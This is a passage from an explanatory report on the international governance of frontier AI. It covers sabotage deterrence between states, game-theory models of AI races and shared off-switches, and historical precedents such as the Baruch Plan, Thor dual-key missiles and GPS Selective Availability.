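For the standoff to stay peaceful, the victim of an attack has to limit its response. States already carry out cyberattacks regularly, so one against an AI project might not lead to war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline goes further than the report it covers, which recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China developing AGI. Missile strikes would carry a greater risk of war, because no nuclear power has bombed another's civilian technology companies.

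Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and may start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger comes from the race itself and would be worse without agreed steps of escalation. They acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Their comparison with Iran has become less convincing, because the United States and Iran were at war less than six months after they made it. That war is hardly an example of retaliation staying limited, though it does not prove that preemption always escalates.

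Delaney estimates the chances of the whole sequence, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Estimated probability |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

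Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, and the second step requires attacks, whereas in the proposal's best case the threat works and nobody attacks. Still, the analyst thinks the logic will probably fail at some step, despite finding it fairly strong.

### From threats to negotiated limits

The 2025 paper treats the standoff as temporary. It mentions joint off-switches, and its conclusion describes how governments might negotiate a supervised way out. Hendrycks and Khoja expand this into a sequence that moves from spying and the threat of sabotage to inspections and enforceable agreements. They think wary governments would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect cheating and stop it. ("Treaty proposals and the US–China talks" covers how inspections might work.) Delaney describes a similar success case, a long joint slowdown, on the reasoning that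 if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see these from outside and would have more time to act. But the limit would also hold back much harmless and useful AI. It would also have to apply to many existing data centres, and companies and governments are adding almost $1 trillion worth this year.

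Other researchers want to remove the threat altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both disperse and protect their data centres and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry more resilient. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their existence. These proposals make sense if AI advances as gradually as Mazarr expects. If recursive self-improvement gave one country a sudden lead, its rivals would have only its promises to rely on, and its protected data centres would be much harder to disable.

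A negotiated limit might not last long either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading powers, each of which could gain by advancing in secret. In its main example, voluntary cooperation can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling the cost prevents the pause from starting. If the country that is behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

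## How separate switches produce a race

Most switch holders can stop their own AI but not a rival's, so whether stopping makes sense depends on what they expect the rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, explains how they can all keep going even when they would all rather stop. It also helps compare rules for sharing one switch among several holders.

### Two powers and one warning

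Suppose two equally matched powers each have an off-switch for their own frontier AI, and both see a warning that the next generation may escape control. Each must decide whether to use its switch without knowing the other's decision. The table gives the payoffs for one power, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Own choice | The other stops | The other continues |
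| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 |

Stopping together is best for both powers because it removes the danger and leaves neither behind. If only one stops, it falls behind the other, and both remain in danger.

Let p be the chance that the other side stops. Stopping is then worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Stopping is better only if 4p > 2p + 1, or p > 1/2. If p is 40%, a power should continue (1.8 against 1.6), and if p is 60%, it should stop (2.4 against 2.2).

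This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate but only if it expects the other to. It has two stable outcomes, one where both sides stop and one where both continue, and the same two governments could end up in either. Verification can change the decision by raising p from 40% to 60%, without changing either side's aims.

If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the leader expects to dominate the other side permanently, continuing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more than the 4p from stopping. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1, although both could have had 4 by stopping. Even certainty that the other side will stop no longer gives a side reason to stop, because continuing would then yield 5 instead of 4.

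Verification can still help if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose there is an even chance that a power that has stopped will detect the cheating and restart in time, leaving both with 1. Continuing alone is then worth 3 on average and stopping alone 0.5, so this is an assurance game again, and stopping makes sense if p is above one third. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly compares possible agreements to find which would give the first side to break it the smallest increase in its chance of winning. The time available to respond can shrink during a pause. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader when the pause begins, but less than six months two years later, because it keeps adding chips.

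### Which game are the powers playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a government that pauses alone always ends up worse off. That conclusion follows almost automatically because the formula has no term for catastrophe. The paper omits one because defeat by a rival seems immediate and loss of control seems distant, which may well be how some officials think.

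*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, includes the risk of catastrophe in the payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If someone does, everyone loses D in a catastrophe with probability q; otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. Building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is below W/(W + D). When q reaches that threshold, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

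That condition does not depend on how bad losing would be. Fear of being left behind is a reason not to stop alone, but it gives neither government a reason to cheat on a rival that has already stopped. This is a good reply to the claim that the danger of losing makes any agreement impossible. However, an agreement holds only if both governments believe that q is high enough. If Washington put q at 20% and Beijing put it at 2%, with catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, Beijing would still expect to gain by cheating.

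The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result by comparing the benefit of being first with the perceived risk of hurrying. Both countries accelerate if the benefit is larger. Cooperation can be stable if the risk is larger, though they may still accelerate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level, since cutting corners could then decide who wins. With a wider gap, the leader may prefer to pause, while the country behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake. The leader's restraint is then genuine but does not produce a joint stop.

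All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker, but a president may want to stop and be unable to make companies comply. The simple table also treats p as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A government that continues because it distrusts its rival may therefore be causing the behaviour it fears.

### Racing to the precipice

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

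Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en). The other two cases need more algebra but involve the same trade-off:

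| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead over the second team | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the formula for the chance of disaster changes once µ is large enough. In the first case, the chance is zero once µ reaches en. In the second, it is (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n] once µ reaches en − e + 1. In the third, the formula gains the term (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n] when µ is above e.

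With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely here, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, because teams have less reason to risk a disaster to avoid losing to a friendly rival.

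Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close risks losing if it is careful. Teams without this information choose a moderate level of caution.

The teams would be better off if they could agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff in this model. For two teams with maximum enmity and no information, the payoff is 0.25 each. If both took full precautions, each would get 0.5.

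### What later models change

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cannot stop, and at maximum enmity they consider a disaster no worse than losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues let states pause and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. They find that under these assumptions, a joint pause can be in each side's interest.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which a developer moves faster each time it skips safety but also becomes more likely to suffer a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a race game. Participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choices. Players in a game have much less at stake than a government, but the result fits the worry that a country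 might take more risks if it sees one last chance to catch up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, but when it is high, racing is replaced by pacing, in which both firms stay within what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Firms can keep to the safe pace because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race from then on.

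That threat works only if they can see each other's progress. If new models stay secret for a time before release, a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and at moderate risk a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safest applies to teams that choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what they learn. Knowing how capable a rival is can encourage risk-taking, but knowing that the rival is keeping an agreement gives a reason to keep it too. Inspectors would often learn both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that verification could steady the early race but cause a sprint near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to win deploys an unsafe system first. It proposes sharing the prize so that coming second is less frightening.

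In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. In the model, three equal labs move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. If one rule bound all three, they would accept another month's delay whenever it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would accept the same delay only for a reduction of about 8.3 points.

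The racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The racing figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition to match them. They are not a forecast, and the difference between the two cases is more informative than the figures for either one. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

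With two labs, Gan's chance of catastrophe falls to 53%, and with four it rises to 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each lab also adds its own danger, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The race disappears if every lab publishes its findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

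### One system, five switch holders

Putting one system under several holders avoids a race between them, but they need a rule for how many must agree before it is stopped. Suppose five holders share an off-switch. Each has a 2% chance a year of a false alarm and an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency, and their mistakes are independent. With a threshold of one, any holder can stop the system, and the chance of a false stop in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. With a threshold of five, all of them must agree, and the chance that they stop the system in a real emergency is only 0.8^5, or about 33%.

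| Holders who must agree | False stops per year | Emergencies missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.67% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 26% |
| All 5 | Almost 0 | 67% |

A single holder would have a 2% chance of a false stop and would miss 20% of emergencies. Requiring two or three of five holders to agree lowers both rates, because the holders can correct each other's mistakes.

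The best threshold depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false stop. If emergencies happen once a century on average, letting any two of the five holders stop the system is best when a missed emergency is between about 7 and 1,400 times as bad as a false stop. Below that range, a stop should require three holders, and above it, any one holder should be able to stop the system. Three might be right for a chatbot, but for a system that could kill millions of people, even one false stop every ten years or so could be worth tolerating.

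These figures leave out the time needed to reach agreement, which could matter more than the voting rule in a fast emergency. They also treat false alarms in the same year as simultaneous, so they overstate false stops when more than one holder must agree.

### The unilateralist's curse and the veto

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why an action is taken too often when anyone can take it alone. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking the action is good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, a single person would wrongly go ahead with a harmful project about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that somebody does is about half. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

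Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most reluctant person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

The curse also applies to launching AI systems. If five developers could each release a dangerous model, the least worried developer determines whether it is released. If the five run separate systems with separate off-switches, stopping all of them requires all five developers to recognise the danger. If each has the same 80% chance of doing so, at least one system keeps running in 67% of emergencies. This is the worst rule in the table for missed emergencies, and the developers are under it without having chosen it.

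Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a stronger case before acting alone, or accept a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines.

The main objection is that deferring to the group would also have stopped some rebels who did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends acting alone more generally. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but notes that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials will check for side effects.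 Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. The curse also matters more for launching a system than for stopping one, since switch holders can usually reverse a mistaken stop but may be unable to recall a system that has escaped.

### Selfish holders and shared mistakes

The calculation for five holders assumes that they are honest. Suppose instead that one is the developer, which will never agree to stop a profitable system. If all five must agree, they can never stop it. If only three must agree, the share of missed emergencies rises from 5.8% to 18%, because three of the other four must recognise the danger. If two holders always refuse, the share rises to 49%.

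A holder could also be a rival that always wants the system stopped. If any one holder can stop the system, the rival can do so whenever it likes. If three of five holders must agree, the rival needs two others to back a stop by mistake, and the chance of a false stop is only 0.23% a year. A middle threshold therefore offers some protection against both kinds of selfishness, as long as the selfish holders don't form a majority or join forces.

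Shared information is a more serious problem. If all five rely on the same test report, they will be right or wrong together, so whatever the threshold, they have a 2% chance of a false stop and miss 20% of emergencies. Even if they otherwise judge independently, a 1% chance a year of a misleading report that convinces all five raises the false-stop rate under a three-of-five rule from 0.008% to about 1%. In June 2026 Washington acted on a report that some officials reportedly came to think was misleading. Requiring more votes would have helped only if some voters had tested the model themselves.

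Holders may also vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the result only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may reason that the others must have evidence of guilt, and vote to convict too. If enough jurors think this way, unanimity can make wrongful convictions more likely. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that many participants voted to convict when their own information suggested innocence, although the groups' verdicts did not entirely match the theory.

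A switch holder who sees no danger while four others want to stop faces the same choice. If the four judged independently, their alarms multiply the odds of a real emergency by about 500,000, even after allowing for the fifth holder's doubts, so it makes sense to agree. If they all read the same report, the odds rise only about eightfold, and it may be right to refuse. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses an old response to this problem. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted a defendant whom every judge wanted to convict. Complete agreement is a reason for suspicion if someone may have gained control of the judges.

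### The spiral of dependence

Cutting off access to an AI system can lead to several systems with separate switches. Customers who lose access, or fear losing it, look for a replacement, as Europe is doing with data centres and China with chips. Some replacements come from new developers, which join the race. The holder of the original switch cannot stop the new systems, so it has less influence in a real emergency. It may then tighten control over its remaining customers, which gives them another reason to leave.

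Suppose a supplier can switch off AI in 100 data centres, and each cutoff leads a fifth of the remaining customers to leave. After three cutoffs, it can reach only 51 of the data centres. If the customers end up divided among three developers, each with an 80% chance of recognising an emergency, the chance that at least one misses it and leaves its AI running is 49%, compared with 20% for the original supplier alone. This example ignores the cost of leaving, which is high for frontier AI and slows the departures. It also treats every cutoff alike, although customers would probably forgive a safety stop that applied to everyone and came with published evidence.

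The argument for letting the spiral continue is that a single switch holder can dominate everyone who depends on it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, traces this concern to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large country can turn smaller partners' dependence on its trade into political power. The paper adds that economic and political power tend to reinforce each other, so a sole supplier could become harder to replace the longer others wait. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, explains that a foreign power controlling the only source of something essential can threaten to withhold it, but loses that power when buyers have several sources. Maintaining several sources duplicates effort and reduces efficiency.

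New frontier developers can also make the AI race more dangerous. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on whether one fears an accident or domination more, and a government that has just been cut off will probably fear domination. But protection from a cutoff does not always require another frontier developer. The French hospital could fall back on an older open-weight model without anyone racing to build a stronger one.

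## Earlier attempts at shared control: nuclear weapons and satellite navigation

Governments have previously had to choose between sharing control of a powerful technology and building their own. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and put dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. From 1958 Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles that needed a key from each country to launch. In the 2000s Europe began building its own satellite navigation system because it depended on an American one. Writers on AI frequently cite the nuclear cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use them and found that they often treat the history as a warning or a source of ideas instead of a model to copy.

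### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began with a report that a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspectors alone could not stop governments from secretly building bombs, so they proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. It would spread its plants across many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, none would be far ahead.

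Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the Authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and have the power to license and inspect the rest. This would make cheating easier to spot, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules. Baruch also wanted swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought there would be no time for long debates in the Security Council, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

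Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed doing things in the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey uranium deposits | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up once controls were working | Destroyed within three months |
| Checking | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects others | No inspectors in the original proposal |
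| Punishment | No veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to a veto |

The order of steps in the American plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and atomic plants while the United States went on making bombs. American bombers could also have used a list of those plants to find their targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, secrecy about their uranium and their scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through and lost little.

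The Soviet order of steps would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise, with no way to check whether Stalin was building some. American troops were going home, and officials were counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Inspections could not easily solve this, because the Soviet government would have seen any scheme thorough enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat.

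The argument over the veto mattered less than either side suggested. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which a veto at the United Nations could not prevent.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway's account based on Stalin's files, shows that Stalin made a small concession in November 1946. He approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he would have kept his veto. On 30 December the Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

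### Could the two sides have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not mean he wanted them to succeed. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

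Others put more of the blame on Washington. The historian Shane Maddock discusses the possibility that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, says the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the consultants' report before Baruch changed it. Oppenheimer called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

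The evidence from Moscow makes it doubtful that the consultants' gentler version would have worked either, at least while Stalin was alive. But the dispute over who should go first did not depend on Stalin, since two well-meaning governments would also have had to settle it.

With no agreement in place, some American generals and commentators proposed destroying the Soviet programme before it could produce a bomb. At the end of 1947, the United States had 13 atomic bombs and little idea which targets to use them on. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence analysts.

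### An atomic authority for AI?

The problem of who goes first would arise again in any AI agreement. Suppose Washington, with the stronger AI industry, asked Beijing to declare all its data centres now and promised to limit American developers later. Chinese officials could make Wallace's objection almost word for word, and might also notice that the list would help saboteurs. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson from 1946, warning that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the 1946 plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. An AI agreement might avoid some of the difficulty by moving in small steps, with each side revealing or giving up something of similar value at the same time.

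The Authority is harder to copy for AI. It was supposed to control a scarce material, and anyone who seized one of its plants would still have had to make a bomb, which would have given others some warning. A government that seized a data centre holding a frontier model's weights could run the model the same day and send copies elsewhere before anyone voted on a punishment. Most data centres also do ordinary commercial work, so seeing one in operation is not evidence of cheating. And private companies build most AI, whereas governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s.

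The planners made technical mistakes even about uranium. They expected the Authority to hand out "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but such fuel turned out to be impossible to make. They also thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling every mine had become impractical. Plans to control AI through its chips similarly depend on frontier chips staying difficult to produce.

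Writers on AI disagree about how much of the 1946 concept of international control to keep. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive it and accept that governments would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) says there is no political appetite for anything even as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the much weaker body that governments set up in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian nuclear work. Other critics in Hatz's review object that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that no event has alarmed the world about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb.

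Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful, but only about AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips, and nuclear arms control offers more than 50 years of experience in checking physical things. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also covers, support controls on chips but point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a model's weights. Counting chips may therefore help governments stop the training of a new model, but it is much less useful against a model that people have already copied.

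Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The IAEA's survival for almost 70 years supports this. But partial measures also have drawbacks. Summerscales writes that the American programme of sharing civilian nuclear technology, from which the IAEA grew, helped some countries move toward building their own weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows heavily from arms control, acknowledges that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a plan, not that it will work.

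### Two keys to one missile

Sharing control is easier between allies. In February 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Thor missiles, which could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead 1,500 miles. The UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) gave Britain ownership of the missiles but kept the warheads in "full United States ownership, custody and control", as American law required. The two governments would decide jointly whether to launch.

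*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains how this worked for the 60 missiles. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so Britain could prevent a launch and the United States could prevent a nuclear explosion. Each government sent its orders down a separate chain of command. In the terms of "How separate switches produce a race", this was a threshold rule of two out of two.

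The dual-key system was less secure than it sounded. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. Twigge and Scott think it was perhaps not impossible for a British crew to arm a missile without American consent. They consider the reverse almost inconceivable, because only one American took part in each launch.

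The need for speed also weakened American control. The original plan was to store the warheads separately and fit them in a crisis. Fitting warheads from the store at Lakenheath would have taken 57 hours, while a missile with its warhead already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected as little as 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. American officials had told Congress that they would keep warheads and missiles apart. A briefing for the secretary of state described the claim that the new arrangement was exclusive American custody as a "strained interpretation", since the only real control the Americans still had was one of the firing keys.

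A joint decision also depends on people being able to reach each other. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, remembered that neither the Air Ministry in London nor the American bomber headquarters answered his calls. However, one of his senior officers later described continuous contact with both.

### Locks inside the weapons

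Elsewhere in Europe, the main protection for American weapons was often a guard. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, built-in locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code, for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The early links were fairly simple combination locks, but later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Thor missiles never had these locks, and Britain began retiring the missiles within months of Kennedy's order.

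| Control | Who held it | What it could prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British key on Thor | Royal Air Force officer | The launch |
| American key on Thor | US Air Force officer | Arming of the warhead |
| Permissive action link code | American command | Arming by anyone without the code, including American troops |

An ally whose aircraft carried locked American bombs could still veto their use, because its own pilots had to fly the planes. But with either a key or a lock, the ally could not make Washington agree to a launch, so these arrangements did not satisfy allies who feared that the United States would abandon them.

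Britain kept a bomber force under its sole control alongside the shared Thor missiles. In 1962 the defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, recommended retiring Thor, partly because it was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent". That December Britain agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines and fit them with British warheads. Britain could fire these missiles without American permission but needed American help to maintain them.

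French President Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and he refused to allow American nuclear weapons in France unless France controlled them. France tested its own bomb in February 1960, turned down an offer of Polaris missiles in 1963, and left NATO's military command in 1966.

### A dual key for a running system

The allies' experience suggests that shared control of AI would do more to reassure a government that fears misuse than one that fears being cut off. If France and the United States both had to approve a model's use, France could block uses it disliked, but it could not keep a French hospital's model running after the United States withdrew its consent.

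Dual-key control of missiles can't simply be applied to AI systems, because a missile does nothing until both officers act. If either one refuses or can't be reached, the missile isn't launched. A model in service is already running, so if stopping it took two keys, either holder could keep a dangerous system going by refusing to turn theirs. A closer equivalent would be a system that runs only while both holders keep renewing their permission, as discussed in "Chips that need several parties' permission". But then either holder could shut down a model that a hospital relies on, even by accident. Frequent refusals to launch a missile do no harm in peacetime, but frequent shutdowns of the model could harm the hospital's patients.

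Warheads are also easier to guard than models. An American officer could check that nobody had taken a warhead by counting them, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A lock on the weights, such as encryption that needs keys from two governments, protects them only until somebody obtains an unlocked copy, and the chips have to unlock the weights to run the model.

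Some people who write about AI still consider the locks a useful precedent. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which bears on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information about its own weapons. Two AI powers could have the same problem, since an engineer explaining how to stop a runaway model might also have to reveal how the model works or which weaknesses would let an enemy stop it.

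### Satellite navigation and the signal that Washington could blur

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let civilians use it for free, but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. A GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, so an error of a millionth of a second in a satellite's clock makes that distance wrong by about 300 metres. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon varied the satellites' clocks so that civilian positions were usually accurate to only about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the error.

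The policy was awkward even for the United States. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon turned the errors off because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones. Meanwhile, the US Coast Guard helped ships get around the errors by placing receivers at known locations, measuring how far off the signal was, and broadcasting the correction.

The errors constantly reminded Europeans that a foreign military controlled a service on which their ships, aircraft and phone networks increasingly relied. The Pentagon could degrade or withdraw the service without owing them compensation. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a civilian system, Galileo, partly out of fear of this American control and partly to win business for European industry.

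President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS in May 2000, making it up to ten times as accurate. He also said that the United States could now deny the signal region by region if its security required. European governments went ahead with Galileo in 2002 anyway. The American satellites could still degrade the signal if a later president ordered it. In September 2007 the Pentagon announced that it would remove this capability from the next generation of satellites it bought. The first of them reached orbit in December 2018, when Galileo was already in service.

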